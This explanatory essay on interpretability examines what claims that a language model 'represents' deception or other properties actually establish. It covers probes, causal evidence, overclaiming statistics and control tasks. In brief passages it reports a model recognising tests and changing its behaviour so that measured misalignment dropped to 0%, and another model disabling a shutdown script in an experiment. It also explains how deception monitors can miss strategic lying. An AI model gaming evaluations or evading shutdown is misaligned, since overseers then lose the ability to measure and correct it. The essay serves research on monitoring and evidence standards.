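# Graded claims about what the internal representations of language models encode

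## What does it mean to say that a model represents something?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained AI models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers design its training procedure, but they have to find out afterwards what the network has learned. Many of the claims that interpretability researchers publish take the form "the model represents X", where X might be a part of speech, the sentiment of a review, the harmfulness of a request or an intention to deceive.

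Claims about what a model represents now matter outside research, because developers have turned the techniques behind them into monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how a diagnostic tool built to locate information in a network came to be used to flag high-stakes or deceptive interactions. The claim that a model "represents deception" can mean several things, and whether such a monitor will catch the model lying depends on which one is meant. Someone who hears only the claim may well conclude that it will.

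### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has several thousand entries in a mid-sized model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually some dozens. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, an attention step carries information from one token's position to another, and then a small network transforms the vector at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that the result is a running sum. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so the vector after layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of the first twenty layers.

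An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. The activation for "bank" starts out the same in "river bank" and "savings bank", but differs a few layers later because attention has added information from the previous word.

A single entry of an activation seldom has a clear meaning, and it may be high for several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look at directions, which combine all the entries in fixed proportions. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. It is a useful approximation with known exceptions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists among them the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

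### A probe in two dimensions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. Suppose activations had two entries instead of several thousand, and suppose a researcher has a pile of replies that people have labelled honest or deceptive. She records the activation at the last token of each reply. A training algorithm then looks for a weight for each entry, such that the weighted sum comes out high for deceptive replies and low for honest ones. Say it settles on the weights (0.8, 0.6) and a threshold of 2.5. A reply with the activation (3, 1) scores

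0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0,

which is above the threshold, so the probe's verdict is "deceptive". A reply with the activation (1, 2) scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.0, and the verdict is "honest". The weight vector is the direction, and the score measures how far an activation reaches along it. That is all there is to a linear probe. If its verdicts on replies it never saw in training are right more often than chance, the property is decodable.

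Accuracy depends on the threshold, so papers often report AUROC instead, which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three deceptive replies score 5, 4 and 2 and three honest ones score 3, 1 and 0, the deceptive reply scores higher in eight of the nine deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

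Anyone running a monitor has to pick a threshold, and because most traffic is innocent, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold was set so that 2% of neutral turns raised a false alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

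A probe leaves the model alone. Three other techniques change the activations and then check what the model does:

- Erasure removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction, so that (3, 1) becomes (0.6, −0.8) and scores 0, as every other activation does after the same treatment.
- Swapping, or an interchange intervention, puts in the corresponding part from another input, so that (1, 2) becomes (1.8, 2.6) and takes over the other reply's score of 3.0.
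- Steering adds a chosen amount of the direction to whatever was there before, so that (1, 2) plus twice (0.8, 0.6) gives (2.6, 3.2), with a score of 4.0.

### What early users concluded from high accuracy

*Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) critical review of the method, traces it to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that older language systems assigned to each word. They wanted a finer measure of what the vectors contained than performance on an end task. A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight probed a neural translation system with no built-in grammar. They asked what syntactic information it had learned, "and how much", so researchers were asking about degree almost from the start. Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for vision models around the same time.

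The conclusions were often less graded than that question. When a classifier could recover the tense of a sentence from its vector, Conneau and colleagues took this to mean that the encoder was "storing readable tense information". Belinkov himself, in earlier work with colleagues, had used a probe's accuracy as a stand-in for the quality of the representations. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema held that a complex probe might infer features the network never uses, and placed more trust in a linear one. Failure counted as evidence too: if no classifier could predict a property from the vectors, Adi and colleagues concluded that the vectors did not encode it, or at least not in a useful way. (The circular days of the week show the risk in that inference, since a linear probe can miss what a different kind of probe would find.)

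According to Belinkov, early work largely assumed that a model uses the information a probe finds. He thinks it is hard to support absolute claims about the quality of a representation but possible to support relative ones, such as claims about how easily one can extract a property.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The model represents deception" may assert any of the following:

1. A probe can predict the label "deceptive" from the activations better than chance.
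2. The signal follows what the text means and stays put when only the wording changes.
3. The model uses the signal in producing its output.
4. All of this holds beyond the data on which researchers tested it.

None of these follows from the one before it. In an invented example, researchers stage 1,000 conversations with a used-car dealer's chatbot, instructing it to hide a gearbox fault in half of them and to disclose it in the other half. A probe at layer 20 separates the two halves almost perfectly, so the label is decodable. But nearly all the honest replies contain the word "repair", and nearly all the deceptive ones contain "drives like new". When the researchers run the probe on a conversation in which the chatbot truthfully says that a car drives like new, the probe's score rises sharply, because it has learned to detect the phrase rather than deception.

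No accuracy figure from the original data could have revealed this. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why with a simple calculation. Let T be 1 for deceptive replies and 0 for honest ones, and let N be 1 for replies with some other attribute that tends to accompany deception and 0 for replies without it. A score equal to T ranks every deceptive reply above every honest one. So does T + 0.5N, which gives deceptive replies 1 or 1.5 and honest ones 0 or 0.5. Both scores have an AUROC of exactly 1, but only T + 0.5N changes when N changes and T does not.

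Klein trained probes for whether a restaurant review praises the service, using data in which opinions of food and service agreed in 90% of reviews. Several probes on Qwen2.5-7B had statistically indistinguishable AUROCs, but rewriting only what a review said about the food shifted their "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Most of this effect disappeared when Klein trained on data without the correlation, which indicates that the probes' training data was the main cause.

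A probe can also reach high accuracy while relying very little on what the model has learned. In a simulation by Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, a linear probe on an untrained network with random weights recovered the hidden variables about as well as one on a trained network, once the network was around 100 units wide. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, names two other explanations that a researcher has to exclude before treating a probe's success as evidence of competence. The information may be present but the model may not use it, or the probe, which is trained on labelled examples, may have learned to infer the property from surface patterns.

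Some authors explicitly make the smaller claim. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that activations carry an ordered signal of how well supported a medical claim is. It also reports that this signal is largely lexical, meaning that it reflects the words people use when they write strong and weak claims.

Back at the dealership, the researchers rewrite their conversations until the wording gives nothing away. A new probe still works. Its score holds steady under paraphrase and changes when the facts about the car change, so the signal now follows meaning. They erase it, and the chatbot goes on hiding the gearbox fault exactly as before. Nothing later in the network depended on that signal. (Real experiments are messier. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged behaviour does not prove disuse, because a redundant copy of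 the information may keep the behaviour going. In an invented case one can stipulate that there is no copy.)

*AgentDecept* shows the gap in a real setting. Its probes ran on activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, but the deceptive transcripts in the test came from Gemini. The probed model had only processed a record of another model's behaviour, so the probes picked up information about someone else's deception. Lee and colleagues distinguish formation, whether a property becomes decodable on the way from the input to the activation, from use, whether it makes a difference on the way from the activation to the output. A probe gives evidence only about formation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not the claim that the model represents refusal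 there. They find that authors repeatedly move from the first claim to the second.

Suppose the researchers find a signal that also passes this test. When they erase it, the chatbot discloses the fault unprompted, and when they steer along it, the chatbot hides faults it was instructed to disclose. The model therefore uses the signal in used-car sales. But when a colleague tries the same direction on a model that is falsifying a quarterly financial report, the probe does no better than chance and erasure changes nothing. The direction may have had to do with defects in goods, or with sales talk. Published results diverge at least as much. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites one study in which deception probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception not seen in training, and another that reported 0.374, worse than guessing, for instructed deception.

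Philosophers may set further conditions before they say that a model represents something. One such condition, which Millière takes from Shea, is that the model could get it wrong.

### Three meanings of "graded"

If some of the four claims can be true while others are false, a yes or no to the whole sentence loses information. A graded answer seems better, though people grade different things.

One way to grade a claim about representation is by the degree of encoding or use. A probe can reach an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.98. Rewriting the food sentence can move the service score by a fifth of the gap or by four fifths. Use also varies in degree. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as the fraction of performance on a behaviour that the model loses when researchers knock out a given component.

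The strength of the evidence is a separate matter. It is how sure we can be of the figure just quoted, and it increases with larger samples, controls for wording and replication on new data.

Claims about representation also differ in the range of conditions they cover. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, property and dataset, and their survey shows how much results depend on each. Nanda and colleagues probed a small model trained on records of the board game Othello for whether a piece was black or white, and got 62–75% accuracy. When they probed instead for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. Only the definition of the property had changed. In an older example, GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

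A single passage can grade all of these. In a June 2026 assessment of its model Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", and that awareness of being evaluated had so far produced only modest effects on behaviour. "Appear" describes the strength of the evidence, "largely" the degree of encoding, and "modest" the size of the effect on behaviour. "So far" limits the claim about behaviour to the conditions observed to date.

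A single hedge can leave it unclear whether a signal is weak or the evidence for it is. Suppose one deception probe has an AUROC of 0.62, with a sampling error of about 0.01 either way, on 10,000 fresh conversations from five sources, with the wording balanced between honest and deceptive replies. Another has an AUROC of 0.98 on 40 conversations, all by one writer, and nobody has checked the wording. An abstract could describe either result as "partial evidence that the model represents deception". Applied to the first probe, the phrase would express near certainty about a weak signal, since more data of the same kind would hardly change the figure. It would express only a guess about a strong signal in the second, because an afternoon of rewriting the 40 conversations might confirm the signal or eliminate it. A team choosing a monitor should reject the first probe as it stands and test the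 second further.

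## How far do published claims outrun their evidence?

A researcher who has shown only that a property is decodable, but writes that the model "represents" it, has claimed more than her experiment supports. Joshi and colleagues have tried to count how often this happens. They use the causal ladder, a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl that sorts questions about cause and effect into three rungs by the evidence they require. Evidence from one rung is not enough to settle a question on a higher one. The bottom rung covers association, or whether A and B go together. The middle rung covers intervention, or whether changing A changes B. The top rung covers counterfactuals, or whether B would have come out differently in a particular case, given what actually happened, if A had been different.

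### The ladder applied to refusal

A researcher studying how a chat model refuses harmful requests might collect prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, and find that the activations at some layer predict which were refused. This association supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer.

Next she overwrites the activations at that layer and counts refusals again. If the count changes, she can say that intervening there changes how often the model refuses under the conditions she tested. The result would not show that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts of the network may produce refusals too. It also would not show that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

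To answer the counterfactual question, a researcher picks one harmful prompt that the model has already answered and asks what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer applies only to that run. To extend it to other prompts, she would need a theory of how the relevant variables depend on each other.

Joshi and colleagues place activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, on the middle rung, below counterfactuals. They do so even though a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and one activation altered, whereas a doctor cannot go back and withhold a drug already given. In Pearl's recipe, a counterfactual takes three steps: infer the background conditions from what happened, change the variable, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. Patching performs only the second step. It may also disturb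 how later layers process what they receive, in which case the effect reflects the procedure as well as the variable.

This argument works better for concepts than for raw numbers. Changing certain numbers at layer 5 and rerunning the network does show what it outputs with those changes. But unless those numbers encode harmfulness and nothing else, the rerun doesn't show what the network would have output if it had classed the request as harmless.

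### A count of 186 claims

For their pilot study, Joshi and colleagues assembled 50 papers on model internals from 2021 to 2026 and extracted 186 claims. Annotators gave each claim a method rung, for what the experiment can establish, and a claim rung, for what the wording asserts. A claim has a gap if its claim rung is higher than its method rung. The key to the coding, somewhat shortened, was this:

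| Rung | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | linear probing, attention visualisation, logging of activations | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Intervention | activation patching, ablation (knocking out components), steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | causal scrubbing, necessity tests, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores", "the circuit" |

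Of the 185 claims that the annotators could score, 99 (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%) went further than their evidence supported. The gap was one rung for 76 claims (41.1%), typically because a paper used patching and then wrote that a component "performs" a task or that the researchers had found "the circuit". It was two rungs for the other 23 (12.4%), typically because a paper reported a probe result as "the model encodes X". The rate was about the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts does not explain the pattern.

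Papers that search for circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task, had the highest average rate, at 64%. The average was 50% for papers on where models store facts (there were only three), 45% for evaluations and benchmarks, 35% for applied work and 47% for everything else. The applied papers included the report on production probes for Gemini, which Joshi and colleagues cite as an example of wording that matches the evidence. The report says that probes "may be promising" and that they sometimes fail to generalise. Both statements describe how a tool performs and make no claim about what the model computes.

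Thirty-six claims rested on observational methods, 150 on interventions and none on counterfactual methods. Any claim with a verb from the bottom row of the table therefore went beyond its evidence, however good the experiment was. A two-rung gap, the largest the scale allows, is possible only for claims based on observational methods, and 23 of those 36 claims (nearly two thirds) had one.

### Is it fair to put "encodes" on the top rung?

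The grades are defined so that a probing paper that uses "encodes" or "represents" makes a claim two grades stronger than its evidence supports. Whether that counts as overclaiming depends on what the people who write and read such papers take those verbs to mean.

In the coding's defence, Joshi and colleagues set out to measure what a reader could take from a sentence, which may be more than its author meant. A policymaker who reads that a model "represents deception" cannot tell that the author meant "a probe scored well". For the same reason, the annotators put "may encode" on the same rung as "encodes", since the hedge lowers the author's confidence in the claim without changing its content.

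However, the same paper acknowledges that researchers often use "encodes" informally to mean "is decodable from". Its own treatment of the word is also inconsistent. The annotators' codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, but the checklist for authors classes "X encodes Y" as association, so an author who follows the checklist could still be two rungs too high by the codebook. One passage requires evidence that the model uses the information, which an intervention can provide, but in a worked example about the Eiffel Tower, even a counterfactual result is not enough to show that "layer 5 encodes location".

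"Represents" has no settled meaning in older fields either. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021) write in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* that neuroscientists commonly conclude that neural activity represents a stimulus because the two correlate. They count correlation as only the first of four criteria for representation. Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers for *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*. Participants read about brain activity in response to faces and other stimuli, and rated six descriptions of it. They were unsure which activity counted as a representation, and preferred causal descriptions, such as "responding to" or "processing" a stimulus.

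That preference suggests that "represents" commits a speaker to more than "responds to" does, which is some reason to code it above bare correlation. But the scientists' uncertainty is a reason not to tie it to any particular rung. Favela and Machery concluded that scientists should reform the concept or drop it. In a commentary on the survey, Richmond (2023) accepts that the scientists were unsure but objects that this conclusion rests on an implausible assumption about how scientific concepts work. Whoever is right, the uncertainty still makes "represents" hard to place in a verb table.

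Medical researchers have tested a similar table on human readers. In *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (2022), Haber and colleagues screened 1,170 articles from 18 journals and asked reviewers how strongly the linking words implied causation. The ratings varied widely. Over half of the reviewers found at least some causal implication in "association", the word cautious authors choose to avoid implying causation. If readers disagree this much about the weakest term, a fixed assignment of verbs to rungs can only be approximate.

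The coding is defensible as a measure of how strongly a text can be read, but not as a count of authors who overclaimed. Joshi and colleagues largely agree, and warn readers not to take the gap rate as a sign of unreliable results in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts. One paper they used to calibrate the annotators claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm. That was more than its methods could establish, but several groups have since replicated its findings.

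### How firm is the figure of one half?

Claude Opus 4.5 first coded the claims under human oversight, and 84% of the 43 claims checked against the source papers needed no correction. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then rated every claim again from a fixed prompt. Before looking at the data, Joshi and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.6 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.66 on the method rung but 0.56 on the claim rung, the contentious half of the comparison, where all seven models agreed on only 34.4% of claims.

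In the fixed-prompt rerun, Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9% of claims, compared with 53.5% in the original coding. The same model had read the same claims, so the difference of almost 12 percentage points comes from the procedure alone. Among the seven models, the rate ranged from 34.4% (DeepSeek V3) to 65.6% (Mistral Large). Reclassifying the 12 claims whose gap came only from a definite article or a conventional verb lowered the original rate to 47.0%. "Between a third and two thirds" would be a safer summary than "roughly half". The sample adds further uncertainty because the 50 papers were not drawn at random and the list is not public.

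Published claims also outrun their evidence in other fields. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* (2026) reports that 27.2% of the statements examined in diabetes guidelines expressed causation more strongly than the studies they cited. This rate is not comparable with the interpretability rate, because the study compared the guidelines' text with the text of the cited studies, not with the methods used.

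### Causal claims with unstated assumptions

A paper's verb can match its method even when the evidence doesn't establish the claim. Suppose a researcher patches ten attention heads, the model's answer changes, and she writes that these heads mediate the behaviour. Her verb and method are both on the middle rung. But if she means that the behaviour normally runs through these heads, she is assuming that the patch did not activate a normally dormant parallel pathway, and that her metric captures the behaviour she cares about. If she means that it runs only through these heads, she is also assuming that she has found every pathway. Statisticians call such conditions identification assumptions, and a large effect does not confirm them.

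Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that papers routinely report a good score instead of stating and defending the assumptions behind their causal claims. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a reason to distrust a good score by itself. It reports that probing, sparse autoencoders (networks trained to break activations into components, few of which are active at once) and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing every finding against explicit alternative hypotheses about what the network computes.

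Lin and Liu audited ten hand-selected papers with a single coder. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have refuted its causal claim, though three offered a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three did so with caveats. The other two, which distinguished the score from the assumptions, were both critiques of existing methods.

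Two human coders then assessed 30 papers. Under a strict rule for settling their disagreements, 19 of the papers substituted scores for assumptions, and under a permissive rule 26 did. The coders found no dedicated assumptions section in any of the papers, which Lin and Liu present as their most robust result. This result is weaker than they suggest, because the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, which would not reveal a section in the body of a paper. The ten-paper audit is better evidence that such sections are absent, because its coder searched the main texts.

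The remedy that Lin and Liu propose comes from econometrics, where authors of causal studies say up front what their conclusions depend on. It has five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or associational.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that identifies the effect.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
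5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues identified a circuit in GPT-2 for working out who receives something in a sentence. A year later, Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can change a model's behaviour through a direction that the behaviour does not normally depend on. If the circuit paper had listed "patching does not activate parallel circuits" as an assumption, reviewers could have asked for a test before publication.

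Lin and Liu respond to the objection that interpretability is engineering and not causal science by saying that the norm applies only to papers that use causal vocabulary. An author can therefore easily avoid the norm by deleting "causes" and "mediates" and leaving out the assumptions. If medical reviewers are any guide, many readers will still infer causation from "is associated with".

### Different claims need different evidence

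A paper on deception or self-preservation may make no claim about activations at all. For research that describes AI failures in such human terms, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of evidence in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*:

- Behavioural evidence establishes that a model does something at a certain rate, in a stated setting and according to a stated evaluator.
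- Functional evidence establishes that the behaviour reliably has a safety-relevant effect in plausible use, for instance that users come away with false beliefs.
- Causal-mechanistic evidence establishes why the behaviour occurs, by means of interventions and tests of rival explanations.

Gupta and colleagues number the levels from 1 to 3, which readers may confuse with Pearl's rungs, but they do not intend a ranking. A study can identify a narrow mechanism without showing that it harms anyone. Behavioural evidence is enough to justify monitoring or a note in a model's documentation. Functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting deployment. A safety case that must remain valid in unfamiliar conditions needs causal-mechanistic evidence.

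Even a plain behavioural claim can go further than its evidence. Gupta and colleagues took existing outputs from studies of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow data makes a model misbehave more widely, and rescored them with different judge models and cut-offs. The misalignment rate for the same text ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, and a judge still rated 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. A study that reports a rate of 6% after training on harmful data would need to compare it with that baseline.

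Probe results fit awkwardly into this scheme because high accuracy on activations is not a behaviour, has no demonstrated effect on users and involves no intervention. Gupta and colleagues say that such correlations cannot support a causal-mechanistic claim. In their own tests, deception probes fired on honest text, which gives a practical reason for the rule.

They also consider the worry that high standards of evidence delay action, as demands for more research once delayed tobacco regulation. They answer that uncertain evidence can justify precautions, provided nobody describes it as settled.

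### The pragmatic reply

Some researchers think the field should worry less about causal vocabulary and more about results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explains why it gave up on completely reverse-engineering networks and now measures progress by proxy tasks. A proxy task is a concrete problem on today's models that stands in for a goal researchers cannot test yet. The task is good if success on it would change researchers' minds about whether they are closer to the goal.

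The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and adjusted its behaviour when it recognised one. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Their understanding of what was going on inside the model was very incomplete, and the vector that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

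Google DeepMind's team also draws on its own disappointment with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations, though nobody knew how that accuracy related to usefulness. The team learned more from testing them on a task. It had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoders would perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

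Joshi and colleagues cite the failure of such probes on unfamiliar data for the opposite purpose. They argue that success on a proxy is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. The training data had not ruled out such explanations for these probes, so a good score in familiar conditions did not show how they would perform in unfamiliar ones. DeepMind's team similarly warns that a lie detector which catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" will score very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.

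The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Google DeepMind's team accepts correctly predicting the effect of an intervention as a proxy task, such as predicting that removing the refusal direction should make a model comply with harmful requests. The team also relies on causal tests in practice. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script in an experiment, the team suspected that the model was confused by conflicting instructions rather than trying to preserve itself. To separate the two explanations, the team changed the prompt rather than the model's activations, adding a line that said shutdown took absolute priority. The model then complied every time.

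The pragmatists are right that a team can do useful work long before it can name a mechanism. If a monitor only has to flag bad conversations of a kind on which the team has already tested it, its error rates there matter more than the verb used to describe what the representation does. But the Sonnet 4.5 audit needed more than a task score, because the 8% shows what the tests had been missing only if subtracting the vector removed the model's awareness of being tested. If the subtraction only made the model behave worse, the figure is an artefact. DeepMind's team calls this a core difficulty of such work. One way to address it is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises just as much.

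## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the model?

A probe's accuracy, like the result of a steering experiment, needs a baseline, because the probe may have learned the task from its labelled examples.

A probe could label parts of speech accurately even if the model had never sorted words into nouns and adverbs. Most English words are nearly always the same part of speech. For example, "dog" is usually a noun and "quickly" an adverb. If a probe can tell from an activation which word it belongs to, it can use its training data to learn which tag usually goes with each word.

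### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. Their method gives it a second task that the model cannot have learned, because the researcher has just made it up:

1. List every word type in the data. A type is a distinct word and a token is one occurrence of it, so "the cat saw the dog" has five tokens but four types.
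2. Draw a random tag for each type from the real tags, with common tags coming up more often. "Dog" might get "adverb".
3. Relabel every token with its type's tag, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new labels, and test it on new sentences.

Each word's label is random but fixed. Nothing about dogs suggests the label "adverb", so the probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label. It can only guess for words missing from its training data. If every token got a fresh random label instead, no probe could memorise anything that carried over to new sentences, and all would score at chance.

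Probe selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of word vectors that ignore context. On the first layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0. A small neural probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was 4.5. The neural probe's selectivity was lower because it was 21.6 points more accurate than the linear probe on the control task's random tags but only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags.

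This shows that the neural probe could have memorised the real tags, though it doesn't prove that it did. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes than the linear probe's 97.2%.

The same thing happened on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word type is randomly assigned to always point to itself, to the first word or to the last. A bilinear probe, the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, for a selectivity of 6.6. The neural probe scored higher on both, with 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was −0.7.

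Smaller probes memorise less. When Hewitt and Liang cut the neural tagging probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, it still got 97.2% of real tags right, but its control accuracy fell to 80.6%. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, was the most popular remedy at the time. It did not help this probe, and at a typical setting it left selectivity at 4.1.

### Two layers that swap places

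Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents them better. Selectivity gives the opposite order. These are the linear probe's results, with control accuracy worked out from the other two columns:

| Activations | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
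| First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on the second layer are 0.6 points less accurate than probes on the first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors, and that probes there rely on it more.

The probe has the same design in every row, so the differences in control accuracy come from the activations. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the layer, and a layer can have higher selectivity just because words are harder to recognise from its activations. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy does not always reverse their order. With the bilinear probe for grammatical dependencies, the first layer leads by 5.2 points in accuracy and half a point in selectivity.

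### Untrained networks as a baseline

The untrained layer in the table has random weights, yet a linear probe on it comes within a point of the trained layers. The neural probe scores 97.1% on the untrained layer, slightly above its 97.0% on the second layer. Random weights preserve much of the information in their input and mix in some from neighbouring words, so a probe can still recover a good deal. Kutluozen and colleagues found the same in a simulation with hidden variables in place of tags. Subtracting an untrained network's score from the trained network's gives an estimate of what training added.

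A probe's accuracy on a randomised network depends on how much of the network the researcher randomises. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, and a probe on the untrained layer above them reached 96%. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, reset every weight in GPT-2, and a neural probe's tagging accuracy fell from 94.0% to 47.9%, still far above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag. The models and data differ, but the gap between 48% and 96% suggests that much of the accuracy on the untrained ELMo layer came from the trained vectors below it.

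*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several such baselines. Researchers can randomise one block of layers, rotate the activations at random, or use a partly trained checkpoint, and each choice isolates a different source of the score. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia language models with sparse autoencoders trained on randomised copies of those models. The automated scores for how well their features could be explained were much closer to each other than to the scores of a control built to score at chance.

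### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the question itself. If probing is meant to find out how much information activations carry about a property, they argue, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag T before looking at the activations R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In their English data, H(T) was 3.61 bits. With activations from BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, their best probe reduced the uncertainty to 0.23 bits.

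They argue that processing data cannot add information about anything outside it, so the activations hold no more information about the tags than the sentence does. But different sentences almost certainly produce different activations, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its activations, and no information is lost. The activations and the sentence therefore hold the same amount of information about the tags, whatever the network has learned. The same argument applies to an untrained network and to any other property of a text.

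On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of the true amount of information in the representation. Asking whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task then presents a false dichotomy. Pimentel and colleagues also question why a probe should have to be bad at memorising to score well, since knowing a language involves memorising thousands of words. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained parameters.

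The theorem is correct, but experiments by Pimentel and colleagues themselves show that it has little bearing on real probes. They compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context and so cannot contain more information than BERT's activations. BERT did no better than fastText in six of the eleven languages they tested. For Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. They attribute this to finite training data, which makes some information harder for a probe to learn to extract. They conclude that researchers should work out how to measure ease of extraction, though they did not attempt it themselves.

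### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues had already proposed one way in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Someone with unlimited computing power could decipher them, so by Shannon's measure they contain the opponent's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from them. Decrypting the messages makes the information usable without adding any Shannon information.

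The measure therefore depends on who is reading. Let V be the set of predictors the reader can use, such as all linear probes. Giving probability p to the correct label costs −log₂ p bits, so confident mistakes are expensive. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average cost that any predictor in V can achieve for the label Y when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest cost without X. Usable information is the saving:

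I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are deceptive. Without the activations, the best prediction gives each label a probability of one half, for a log loss of 1 bit. Suppose the best linear probe is always 80% confident and is right 80% of the time. Its average log loss is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits, so the activations hold 0.28 bits of linearly usable information, little more than a quarter of the original uncertainty.

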